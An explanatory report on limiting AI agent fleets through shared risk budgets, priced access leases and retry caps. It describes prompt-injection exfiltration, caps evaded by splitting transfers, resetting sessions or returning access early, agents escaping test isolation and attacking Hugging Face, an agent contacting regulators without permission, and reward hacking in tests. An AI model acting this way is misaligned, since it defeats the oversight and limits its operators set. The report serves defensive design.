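A median order is worth about $15,000. The company recovers a random share of each order's value, 75% on average, so it loses 25% on average. Charging only the average would leave no room in the budget for larger losses, so the system charges the 95th percentile of the loss, the level that the loss stays below in 95% of cases. Here that is 52% of the order's value, so a $15,000 order takes $7,800 from the budget, although its average loss is $3,750.

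The charge can also vary with the type of action. On a mix of refundable and final orders, charging by type let the agents place 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the orders' face value would allow. The advantage over face value and other flat charges fell to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

A percentile can miss rare but large losses. Suppose an order has a 96% chance of losing nothing and a 4% chance of losing its full $15,000. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so agents could place any number of these orders without using the budget. Mohammadi mentions an alternative, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Under that measure, this order would use $12,000 of the budget.

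### Three ledgers for one order

Software outside the agent looks up each order's charge, which must fit within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the organisation. In the table's example, a $20,000 order has a charge of $10,400.

| Ledger | Budget | Already spent or reserved | Total with the order | Fits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | $12,500 | $0 | $10,400 | Yes |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $90,000 | $100,400 | Yes |
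| Organisation | $250,000 | $242,000 | $252,400 | No |

The software refuses the order because the organisation has only $8,000 left. A $15,000 order would still go through.

The checks need little computing time. Reserving and confirming an amount in all three ledgers took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second. That test ran in one computer's memory and saved nothing to disk, so a system that has to survive crashes would be slower.

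Some harms are hard to express in dollars. *Bounded Agents* uses six limits, including one each for irreversible effects, the total damage an agent could cause, and computing costs. Nobody has to decide how many dollars a leaked customer record is worth, but the operator has to set six limits instead of one.

### What happened in 300 runs

Mohammadi ran each version of the simulation 300 times and counted a run as overdrawn if unapproved losses exceeded the $250,000 risk limit. With only the per-action checks and each agent's rate cap, every run was overdrawn, and the average loss was $600,000, or 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, no run was overdrawn.

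| Agents | Average loss without a shared budget | Average loss with a shared budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Within the $250,000 limit | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | About $120,000 |

The loss with 1,000 agents is 48 times the limit, but only if the limit stays at $250,000 as the fleet grows. A company with 20 times as many agents could probably bear a larger loss. If its limit grew in proportion, the loss would stay at about 2.4 times the limit.

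The shared budget's perfect record is also less surprising than it looks. At 52% of value, $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders, with an average loss of 25%, or about $120,000. Across dozens of orders with independent recoveries, high and low recoveries mostly cancel out, so the total loss is very unlikely to reach twice that amount.

The shared budget also limited how much attackers could move by splitting a transfer. In one test, attackers who controlled some of the agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into parts below the $50,000 cap. The per-action checks let all of it through, and total losses reached 3.9 times the limit. With the shared budget, only $459,000 went through, however finely the attackers divided the transfer.

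### Equal shares and circuit breakers

An operator could avoid a shared ledger by dividing the $250,000 equally. Each agent would then have $5,000 a day, less than the $7,800 charge for a median order. More than half of all orders would fail even on a quiet day. Much of the budget would also go unused, because about 60% of the agents place no order on a day without an alert.

*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents consume, describes more flexible ways to divide a budget. A coordinator can hold back 10% to 15%, divide the rest according to expected need, and return each agent's unused share to a common pool when the agent finishes. If the company expected ten product lines to buy and held back 10%, each of those ten agents would get $22,500, enough for a $43,000 order. But if a price alert also reached the other 40 agents, they would have only the reserve to draw on.

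Separate shares let agents keep spending safely when the network fails. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that if part of the system loses contact with the rest, it can safely spend only from a share reserved for it. A company might therefore give each site a small share for outages and keep most of the budget in a common ledger.

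A circuit breaker needs no shares or reservations, but it reacts only to recorded losses. With a 50-step delay, it reduced the final loss only from 2.4 to 2.2 times the limit. In an eight-hour day, 50 steps would take 24 minutes, and most companies would need far longer to find out what they could recover from a cancelled order. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that only prevention works against irreversible actions, since detection can't undo them.

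### The orders that the budget refuses

With a budget of $250,000, all routine orders before the alert went through, but only about 18 of the 125 orders in the burst (14%) did. Some of the refused orders may have been good purchases, since buying before a price rise can save money. The basic procedure handles orders as they arrive, so the fastest agents use up the budget even if other products matter more. Once the budget is gone, routine orders also fail until the next reset.

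A larger budget lets more of the burst through, but when Mohammadi doubled it to $500,000 and kept the risk limit at $250,000, up to 33% of runs were overdrawn. A $500,000 budget covers about $960,000 of orders, with an average loss of about $240,000, so slightly bad luck pushes losses over the limit. The risk of an overdraft rose noticeably only at budgets above about $375,000. Raising the budget to that level would be safe only if recoveries were independent.

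Mohammadi also tested ways to keep work going without a larger budget. When one workflow misbehaved, capping it at 60% of the budget protected the others, and the share of another workflow's orders that went through rose from 48% to 89%.

Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget, or $12,500, reduced what the splitting attackers could move from $459,000 to $200,000. The 50 limits add up to two and a half times the budget, so an agent can still use budget that others don't need. However, an agent can't place an order above about $24,000, even though the original rules allow $50,000, and twenty compromised agents could still use up the whole budget.

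Long campaigns were harder to stop because a patient attacker gets a new budget at each reset. An additional cap of $375,000 over three windows either stopped legitimate work or had no effect.

The simulation also let an authority approve up to 50 exceptions per window after the budget ran out. This restored 93% of routine work after the burst and added $75,000 of approved exposure. The exceptions had their own allocation, so they left the ordinary budget unchanged and auditors could see them separately. But approved losses don't count as overdraws, so the test couldn't show whether the approvals were wise. At the average loss on a median order, $75,000 is about 20 orders, so the limit of 50 probably had little effect. How well exceptions work in practice would depend on whether the approver could tell a routine order from another panic purchase.

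### When a refund lets agents spend twice

The simulation left out refunds of unused reservations, so it probably overstates how many orders a real system would refuse. But refunds can also cause overspending.

Zhu and Wang give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two agents. One agent makes its payment. The other sends a payment, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes the payment failed and returns the amount to the budget. The first agent then spends that amount, and the delayed payment also goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

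The protocol counts an uncertain payment against the budget until there is proof that it succeeded or can't go through. If neither proof arrives, the system writes off that part of the budget. In tests with crashes, duplicate messages and network failures, the agents never exceeded their total budget. But a run of lost replies could lock up money that the agents need.

Mohammadi's design would cancel old reservations when the budget runs low. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, canceling a reservation is safe only if the system can show that its order never went out. Otherwise the system would be most likely to release money wrongly during a burst, when many orders are waiting for replies.

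### When the charges are wrong

The budget prevents overspending only if the charges reflect what the company could lose. Mohammadi tested several errors, all with a risk limit of $250,000.

| Test | Runs overdrawn |
| --- | --- |
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges set at half the correct level | 32% |
| Attackers' final transfers charged as refundable | 77% |
| Alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
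| Same, with charges corrected after five steps | 39% |
| Same, with charges corrected after ten steps | About 59% |

Halving the charges and doubling the budget both let through twice as many orders, so it makes sense that the two tests gave similar results. When Mohammadi set the charges at four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed business went through. An operator would notice that quickly, but might not notice that charges were too low until losses occurred. It is therefore safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

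Misdeclared transfers caused the most overdraws. Attackers who declared final transfers as refundable moved $1 million, about twice what they could move when transfers were declared correctly. Mohammadi's design therefore has a registry, rather than the agent, determine the type of each transfer from the tool, the web service receiving the request and the returned receipt. The registry charges anything it doesn't recognise at the highest matching rate. The simulation measured the damage when this classification fails but not how often a real registry would fail.

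A trigger that also worsens recovery is harder to guard against because it can cause harm without anyone cheating. If 50 agents buy similar goods on the same morning and the company then tries to cancel or resell them all, it may recover much less on each order. In the simulation, the average loss on a $15,000 order rose from $3,750 to $11,250, while the charge stayed at $7,800.

Correcting the charges during the burst helped only if done almost immediately. The full budget covers about 32 median orders. The agents propose 2.5 orders per step, so they could use it up in 13 steps even if they had bought nothing earlier in the day. After ten steps, there is often little budget left to protect.

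Recoveries worsen in this way in bond markets. *Empirical Evidence for the Structural Recovery Model* (2012) compared default rates and recoveries for risky secured bonds from 2000 to 2010. The correlation was −0.68, so investors usually recovered less when more companies defaulted. The study used overlapping one-year periods and covered only 11 years, so it included few independent bad years. The result is still a reason not to assume that an order's recovery is independent of how many other orders fail.

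The BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, publishes international rules for banks that estimate their own losses on loans. The estimates must reflect an economic downturn where that matters, and must include a safety margin that grows with the likely error. A company with purchasing agents could similarly base its charges against the shared limit on its worst days, if it has records of any.

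Without such records, it could charge each order's full value against the budget. Losses would then stay within the limit even if the company recovered nothing, as long as no order can cost more than its price. But the $250,000 budget would cover only that much in orders. Routine orders in the simulation total roughly $409,000 a day, which uses about 85% of the budget at the usual charge, so charging full value would block almost 40% of ordinary business.

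The simulation can't show how often a company would get its charges right. Mohammadi chose the formula that generated the losses and calculated the correct charge from it. A real company would have to estimate the charge from past orders, perhaps without ever having seen all its agents buy at once. The simulation had no overdraws, which shows that the accounting works when the charges are right, but a deployed system would fail more often, depending on the errors in its charges.

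### How often agents act alike

The simulation also assumes that one event makes many agents act at once. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench tests how agents use tools to help customers, and AgentDojo tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in what they read. Agents given the same τ-bench task took the same kinds of external actions far more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence for a shared trigger, because two agents asked to refund the same order should both refund it.

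The AgentDojo results are more relevant because the agents had different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that met the same planted instruction took the same external action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. A hidden message in a supplier's catalogue might affect most of a purchasing fleet. But the benchmarks don't show how agents respond to a genuine price alert, or how quickly.

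Using models from several companies may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their decisions were after removing the part explained by the gap between price and fair value. If ρ is the average correlation between agents and σ² is the variance of one agent's decisions, the variance of the average across N agents is

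(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the second term was about half of one model's variance, so even a huge fleet would remove only about half of that variance. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. That pattern is tentative because the experiment included only seven models.

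Agents that act alike don't always cause harm. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed fair value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every AI trader received the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level with random traders alone. Similarly, purchasing agents that all respond to the same price alert could save the company money if the alert is correct, but would all waste money if it is false.

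Agents can also copy one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how often others had recommended each song, their choices shifted from those they made independently, usually much more than people's choices had in an earlier experiment. More capable models copied less. A company could reduce copying by hiding agents' orders from one another, but all the agents would still see the price alert.

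Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that measures herding among them in live trading. Laboratory results conflict, and AI agents herded less than people did in experiments by the Federal Reserve.

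Asking agents to behave differently may not be enough. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested 11 agents in a game where the less popular of two choices wins. In mixed groups, the choices made by copies of the stronger model had correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 when the copies should have spread out. Giving each agent a private random number lowered the correlation in two of three group sizes, but few of the agents' choices appeared to follow the number. The test had at most three runs per setting.

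The software that sends a purchasing fleet's orders could space them out more reliably. Suppose it allowed the whole fleet one order every four steps, a rate cap that Mohammadi didn't test. Routine orders arrive about once every 40 steps, so few would have to wait. If an alert worsened recovery and the company took ten steps to correct its charges, two or three orders would go out at the wrong charge, instead of up to 25.

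## Budgets for access rights and acquired resources

An order uses up part of a risk budget once, but a permission or a rented server stays with an agent until somebody takes it back. An agent can therefore build up a lot of power through requests that each look reasonable. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that no longer builds. The agent asks to read the code, then to change it, then for a password to the build server, and then for permission to rent a test server. Each request fits the task, but by the end the agent can read private code, run programs on its own machine and send data out of the company. A manager who looks only at the request for a test server is unlikely to notice this combination.

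Agents also take more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Many agents are given extra access without requesting it. One kind of access token for GitHub, where developers store code in repositories, gives a coding assistant about 40 tools in every repository its user can open. Of those tools, 16 can make changes. To summarise the bug reports in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools.

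### An agent with an open-ended cloud credential

In May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network, to scan it. According to a first-hand account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the agent set up oversized infrastructure, and the operator shut it down after about 24 hours and got an AWS bill of $6,531.30. InfoQ traces the bill to a single credential that had no spending limit and let the agent create cloud resources without restriction.

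The bill averaged about $272 an hour. A rented server usually keeps costing money until somebody shuts it down, even after the agent stops, so a cap that stops only the agent may not stop the charges.

Cloud providers set quotas, which limit how much of a resource an account may have at one time, such as the number of processor cores in one region. A quota limits how fast an account can spend, but not the total. With a quota of 100 cores, at 5 cents per core per hour, an account can spend up to $120 a day on them, or $3,600 in 30 days. The maximum is ten times higher if the same quota also covers machines that cost 50 cents per core per hour, or if the agent can rent 100 cores in each of ten regions. Customers can often get a quota raised by asking the provider, so the agent shouldn't have permission to ask.

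A quota also does little to limit what the agent can do with a server. One small machine is enough to scan a network or store stolen files.

InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account and blocking large machines there, which doesn't affect other teams. The agent could still rent many small machines, so the company also needs a quota and a spending cap.

### Risk tokens for secret documents

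The idea of counting access against a budget is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reviewed how the US government protects secrets. According to The Washington Times (2004), it found the rules so rigid, and security clearance so slow, that frustrated military personnel often bypassed the system. Some staff gave documents too low a classification to make them easier to carry between meetings. JASON proposed judging the risk of each transaction instead of relying on a document's classification. For instance, showing someone a document on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

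JASON wanted to measure the risk of leaks in tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day, according to *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007). Riskier access would require more tokens. By limiting the supply of tokens, an organisation could limit the total damage it expected from leaks. A clearance sets no such limit, because it doesn't distinguish between someone who reads ten documents and someone who reads ten thousand.

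A token system still needs a way to allocate the tokens. Molloy and colleagues proposed an internal market in which employees would buy and sell them, so that the tokens would go to the people who could use them best. In their simulation, a traditional clearance system produced more benefit from shared information than the market did, but it also produced much more harm and a worse return on the risk taken. They had no real data on leaks, so they tested a range of assumed values for benefits and damage.

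A market also creates new risks. An employee could buy up tokens and refuse to sell them, which would keep colleagues from documents they need. Molloy and colleagues suggested raising the price of access for anyone who stockpiles tokens.

Sceptics objected that nobody can measure the risk of a leak accurately. Molloy and colleagues replied that every access system relies on such guesses, and that a limit on tokens holds even if the prices are wrong. But if prices are too low, as with the purchasing agents' charges, spending can stay within the limit while the damage exceeds what the limit was meant to allow.

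### The burden on staff

Most workplaces grant access by job role, which causes problems when someone needs a file that their role doesn't cover. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where 74% of staff could override a refusal of access. Overrides accounted for 17% of all record accesses, too many for anyone to check for misuse.

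Salim and colleagues proposed that staff pay for every access from a budget that expires at the end of each period. In their example, an intern has 200 units a week. An action outside the intern's role costs 35 units, five times the normal price of 7, so the intern can take it in an emergency but no more than five times a week. If the rules forbid one person from combining two roles, such as requesting and approving a payment, the price of the second role is infinite.

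This would be a lot of work for administrators, who would have to price every action and estimate how often each employee needs it. Staff would have to think about their budget while treating patients. They might avoid opening a record they need in case something more urgent comes up later in the week, or rush to spend what is left before the budget expires. A high price could also reveal that a patient is famous and tempt staff to look at the record.

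Hiding the prices would avoid that temptation, but then staff couldn't choose the cheaper, safer way to do a task. Salim and colleagues left tests with real users to future work, so it is unclear how serious these problems would be.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues argue that pricing suits agents better than people, because software can compare prices before every action without getting tired. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so something outside it has to enforce the budget. They call their proposal "elastic least privilege", after the principle that users should have only the access their work requires.

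An agent starts with a small baseline of access that doesn't count against its budget. Its owner sets an envelope, the most access the agent may have without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can lease more access, which uses up some of its budget every minute. The lease ends when its fixed term expires, the agent gives the access back, or the budget runs out. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that rules out certain combinations of access, whatever the agent's envelope or budget.

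The main combination in the example is access to untrusted input (such as bug reports that anyone can write), sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing things. An agent with all three could read a malicious instruction, collect private files and publish them.

Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

cost per minute = (total weight of borrowed access) / (1 − φ)

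where φ is the share of the three dangerous properties that the session already has. Dividing by 1 − φ multiplies the cost by 1.5 with one property and by 3 with two. A third would make the cost infinite, so the system refuses it. Read access has a weight of 1, write access 3, and the right to administer something, such as by changing its settings, 9.

The table shows the access of a coding agent whose baseline lets it read public bug reports, which are untrusted input. Each row adds to the access in the row above. In this example, the owner permits changes to settings, which Parkinson and colleagues forbid in theirs.

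| Access the agent adds | Total weight | Dangerous properties | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Read public code | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Write to that code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Administer the repository | 13 | 2 | 3 | 39 |
| Read private code | – | 3 | – | Refused |

Write access adds 10.5 units a minute to the agent's budget use, though its weight is only 3, because the higher multiplier also applies to the read access the agent already has. Budget use depends on everything the agent holds, so the agent can't reduce it by requesting a powerful combination one piece at a time.

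The budget in the example holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Spending 39 units a minute would empty a full budget in about 18 minutes, but the lease on administrator access would end in less than seven.

In a short simulation, an agent that took account of the charges for access read the code for six minutes to find a fault, then added write access for six minutes to fix it. This used 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both kinds of access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

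### What the budget limits

If e(t) is the total weight of borrowed access at time t, then over any period from t₀ to t₁,

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b(t₀) + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ

where the integral runs from t₀ to t₁, b(t₀) is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate and Δ is any extra budget the owner grants during the period. This is the token-bucket bound, with access held over time in place of a number of actions. Starting from a full budget, the agent in the example can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 weight-minutes in an hour, or 300 if the multiplier is 3 throughout.

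A cloud quota limits only how much an agent has at once, but this budget also counts how long the agent keeps it. A similar budget of server-hours would limit the total cost of rented machines as well as the number running at once.

However, time is a poor measure of the harm from reading. Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an attack in which a public bug report told the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The user had 48 private repositories, and the agent requested access to one a minute. Because of the surcharge for repeated requests, the ninth exceeded the agent's remaining budget, and the owner received a single request covering 22 repositories, an obvious warning sign. The budget ran out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the system withdrew access to all eight repositories it had granted. By then the agent had held each one for at least 11 minutes,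 which is usually long enough to copy it.

A more careful attacker could do much better by giving up access to each repository after a minute. With the same settings, including the surcharge, it could read about 40 of the 48 repositories before a request exceeded its remaining budget. The system would not alert the owner until then. Early return is meant to reward agents that keep access only as long as they need it, but it also lets an agent copy a repository quickly while using little of its budget.

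The ceiling was more effective. It stopped the agent from publishing anything, even after the system had withdrawn the private code, because the session keeps a record of every dangerous property it has had. The same rule can block legitimate work. A developer who wants an agent to move private code into a public repository needs an exception from the owner or a safe way to hand the code to a separate session.

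Nobody has tested elastic least privilege in practice. Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings to illustrate their model, and they don't know whether agents would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save budget by leaving its task unfinished.

The guarantees also hold only if every route to a resource goes through the software that issues access. If a tool contains a stored password, the agent can use that password without the use counting against its budget. If someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outside channel, the ceiling will not stop the agent from combining it with private data and untrusted input.

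### Rules on sequences of actions

AWS already offers rules on combinations of actions in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes the service's earlier policies, which evaluated each request separately before allowing access to a tool. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. One example allows an agent to sell shares only if the same stock and number of shares received approval within the past hour. Another, in AWS's guide to writing these rules, allows a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour. This rule doesn't limit the amount, so the agent could transfer $10,000 to an account it had just looked up.

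AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that the rules can also keep a running total, which catches a series of orders that are each below the approval threshold.

But the total covers only one session and at most 24 hours. The software that sends the requests chooses the session's ID, so an agent that controls the ID can reset the total by starting a new session. Adding or changing one of these rules also ends the open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history.

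AWS offers separate rate limits for each user, but these cover requests, tokens and connection time per second or minute, so they wouldn't cap a day's purchases. Parkinson and colleagues instead keep one budget across all of an agent's sessions. The agent can't open a session itself; the issuing software opens one when the owner starts a task.

A rule restricting combinations of access rights protects better than a cap on their total when a single action can do the damage. An agent can publish a private repository with one read and one write, and any budget large enough for ordinary coding would allow both. In contrast, the DN42 agent ran up its bill by renting too much, so it needed a limit on the amount. An agent that handles private data and also rents servers needs both the rule and the limit.

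A rule can forbid a dangerous combination only if someone has thought of it. A cap on the total also limits combinations that nobody foresaw, but it limits only their size. Rules on combinations can also be too broad. In the earlier example, the auditor was supposed to receive only summary totals. A rule that blocked all outgoing files once the agent had read the raw invoices would stop the leak, but it would also block the legitimate summary. To tell the two files apart, the system would have to track which data went into each one.

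Without such tracking, an agent could also pass private data to an unrelated agent in another session. The second agent's record would show no access to sensitive data, so the ceiling would let it publish what it had received.

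## Retry limits and the chance that an agent leaves its permitted scope

Access rules can have unnoticed gaps, and an agent that keeps retrying a failed task gets more chances to find one. Suppose a company asks an agent to download a file, but the network blocks the address. The agent might try a copy on another site, then look for a way around the block, then use a password it finds in a log. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of going beyond what the company allowed, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will. A retry cap limits this risk by setting a cumulative cap on attempts.

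The 63% figure is for an agent that always makes all 100 attempts. Agents usually finish or give up earlier, so a realistic estimate has to account for those shorter runs.

### Four outcomes for each attempt

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models a run as a series of attempts, each with four possible outcomes. The agent may complete the task within its permitted scope, or stop safely by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a person for help. It may escape, meaning that one of its actions takes effect outside the permitted scope. Otherwise, it continues to the next attempt. If the agent tries to leave its scope and the environment blocks it, the run also continues, because the agent can try again.

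Let s, g and e be the chances of completion, safe stopping and escape on each attempt, and let h = s + g + e be the total chance that the run ends there. To escape on attempt t, the agent must first continue t − 1 times, so the chance is (1 − h)^(t − 1) × e. If the chances stay constant, adding these terms for a budget of K attempts gives the cumulative escape probability:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

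With no limit on attempts, this approaches e/h. The largest budget that keeps it within a tolerance ε is

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If the tolerance ε is at least e/h, the run stays within it without a cap. With a 1% chance of escape per attempt (e), a 10% total chance that an attempt ends the run (h) and a 5% tolerance, the formula gives ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.58, so the cap is six attempts. The probability of escape is 4.7% over six attempts and would be 5.2% over seven.

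A retry cap also stops legitimate work. Suppose each attempt has a 7% chance of completing the task, a 2% chance of stopping safely and a 1% chance of escaping the permitted scope, and the agent otherwise tries again. Without a cap, 70% of runs succeed and 10% escape. With a cap of six attempts, 33% succeed and 4.7% escape. The cap reduces both by the same proportion, as would any other cap if the chances stay constant across attempts. A retry cap is therefore most useful where later attempts are more dangerous, or less likely to succeed, than early ones.

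Lowering the escape chance itself doesn't have this drawback. Bouke splits it into e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries to leave its scope and b is the chance that the environment lets the action through. Training and instructions mainly affect a, while permissions and network isolation mainly affect b. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in 41%. Halving either factor in the example would cut the chance of escape over six attempts to 2.4%. A retry cap would have to fall to two attempts to get below that.

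### Impossible tasks

If some tasks are impossible, later attempts are less likely to succeed. The table shows the probability of escape for a possible task and for impossible ones, assuming a 1% chance of escape on each attempt.

| Task | Safe-stop chance per attempt | Escape within 6 attempts | Within 50 attempts | With no cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible, 7% completion chance | 2% | 4.7% | 9.9% | 10% |
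| Impossible | None | 5.9% | 39% | 100% |
| Impossible | 2% | 5.6% | 26% | 33% |
| Impossible | 20% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

An operator rarely knows in advance which tasks are impossible, but these tasks make up a growing share of the remaining runs as agents keep retrying. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible and agents stop safely 2% of the time, impossible tasks account for more than half of the runs still going after 20 attempts. *The Retry Tax* (2026) shows that spending on repeated attempts can also grow faster than the number of completed tasks.

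Impossible tasks contributed to a serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. They also used the store to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the store to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

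OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board. If agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, 93 came from the 198 unsolved tasks (47% of them) and seven from the other 700 (1% of them). The ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks were discussed, but because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

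Part of the 47-fold difference probably comes from extra attempts, because agents with solvable tasks could finish and leave while the others kept going. An unsolved task therefore didn't necessarily make escape 47 times as likely on each attempt. Discussing a task on the board is also different from attacking another company.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed to work longer. Bouke estimates from OpenAI's chart that participation was about zero at the three lowest of seven effort settings and about 7% at the highest.

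### Fifty agents with six attempts each

If N agents each have K attempts and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − F(K))^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of escape, the chance that at least one of 50 agents leaves its permitted scope is about 91% with six attempts each. Even with one attempt each it is 39%, so no retry cap could keep the fleet within a 5% tolerance. To allow six attempts each within that tolerance, the operator would have to lower the escape chance per attempt to about 0.02%.

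Shared causes can make the 91% much too high or too low. If the agents' escapes aren't independent, Bouke's bounds run from 4.7%, when the agents all escape together or not at all, to 100%. The average number of escapes is 2.3 in either case, as long as each agent's own chance stays at 4.7%.

Suppose the 50 agents always get the same task, one task in ten is impossible, and agents escape only from impossible tasks. To keep the overall average at 4.7%, each agent must have a 47% chance of escaping from an impossible task. At least one agent then escapes on about 10% of tasks, compared with 91% if the agents escaped independently. However, an average of about 23 agents escape on each impossible task, because they share a trigger, as the purchasing agents did.

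Contact between agents can also raise each agent's chance of leaving its permitted scope. Agents shared stolen passwords and working attack methods on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active there during the attack quickly joined in. Testing one agent in isolation would have poorly predicted what this group did.

Separate caps also failed to limit the effort on a single task, because the agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. An operator could fix this by giving each task one retry budget, shared by all the agents working on it. In the example, the escape probability then can't exceed 10%, however many agents there are, provided that they take turns and the operator stops them all as soon as one completes the task, gives up or escapes.

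### What 22 incidents and 102 evaluations recorded

Bouke checked whether published evidence could supply the numbers for the formula, using 22 incidents and 102 evaluations of agent safety from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13 of the incidents, the agent continued instead of stopping. Five reports didn't record whether the agent stopped.

The other four cases varied. Google's Gemini stopped each of three intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model stopped its attack after working out that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times. In another test, a Claude model contacted regulators and the media without permission. Bouke counts this as leaving its scope rather than stopping safely.

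The environment let an out-of-scope action take effect in 20 of the 22 incidents. In 19, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the internet. These figures don't show how often boundaries fail, because people mostly write incident reports after something gets through and don't count blocked attempts. All but one of the incidents happened during testing or training, so they reveal little about the rate in ordinary use.

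Some of the classifications are uncertain. A second reader agreed with the first in 77% of incidents about stopping, but in only 55% about whether the task was possible.

The evaluations could in principle measure the chances directly, but most left out something the formula needs.

| Data | Evaluations with it in full | In part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions that left the scope or broke the task's specification | 87 | 0 |
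| Safe stopping as a separate outcome | 26 | 11 |
| Blocked attempts, separate from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
| Running out of budget, separate from failure | 10 | 10 |
| Published records of each step | 20 | 6 |

No evaluation recorded blocked attempts, exhausted budgets and safe stopping together. The closest one covered 840 runs and recorded the first two, but not whether the agents stopped safely.

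These gaps matter because very different agents can produce the same test result. Suppose 4.7% of runs end in escape when a test allows six attempts. The agent may have a 1% chance of escaping and a 10% total chance of ending the run on each attempt, as in the example. Or it may never finish or stop, and have a 0.8% chance of escaping on each attempt. If the operator raised the cap to 50 attempts, the first agent would escape in 9.9% of runs and the second in 33%.

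The evaluations also used 17 different units to count attempts, from one tool call to a minute of work. An operator who uses a test's escape rate must therefore count attempts the same way.

### Whether later attempts are riskier

The simple formula also assumes the chance of escape stays the same throughout a run. Experiments on cheating suggest it can rise, though cheating in a test is usually less serious than breaking into another company's systems.

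In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the answers in a hidden file and earlier games kept in memory. They often played several games before first cheating by opening the file, but after that they almost always cheated again. A cap of a few games would have prevented some of this cheating, and clearing the models' memory between games might have too. The experiment covered only three models with 20 runs each, and two other models never cheated in this setting.

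Failure can also prompt a model to cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models example code from an agent that had learned to make failing tests appear to pass. GPT-5.5 copied this method in fewer than 1% of its first submissions. When a first submission failed and the model could revise it using the error messages, it cheated in about 15% of cases after seeing three examples and 25% after seeing ten. These rates cover several rounds of revision and only the tasks that GPT-5.5 failed at first, so they don't show how much the risk rose on each attempt.

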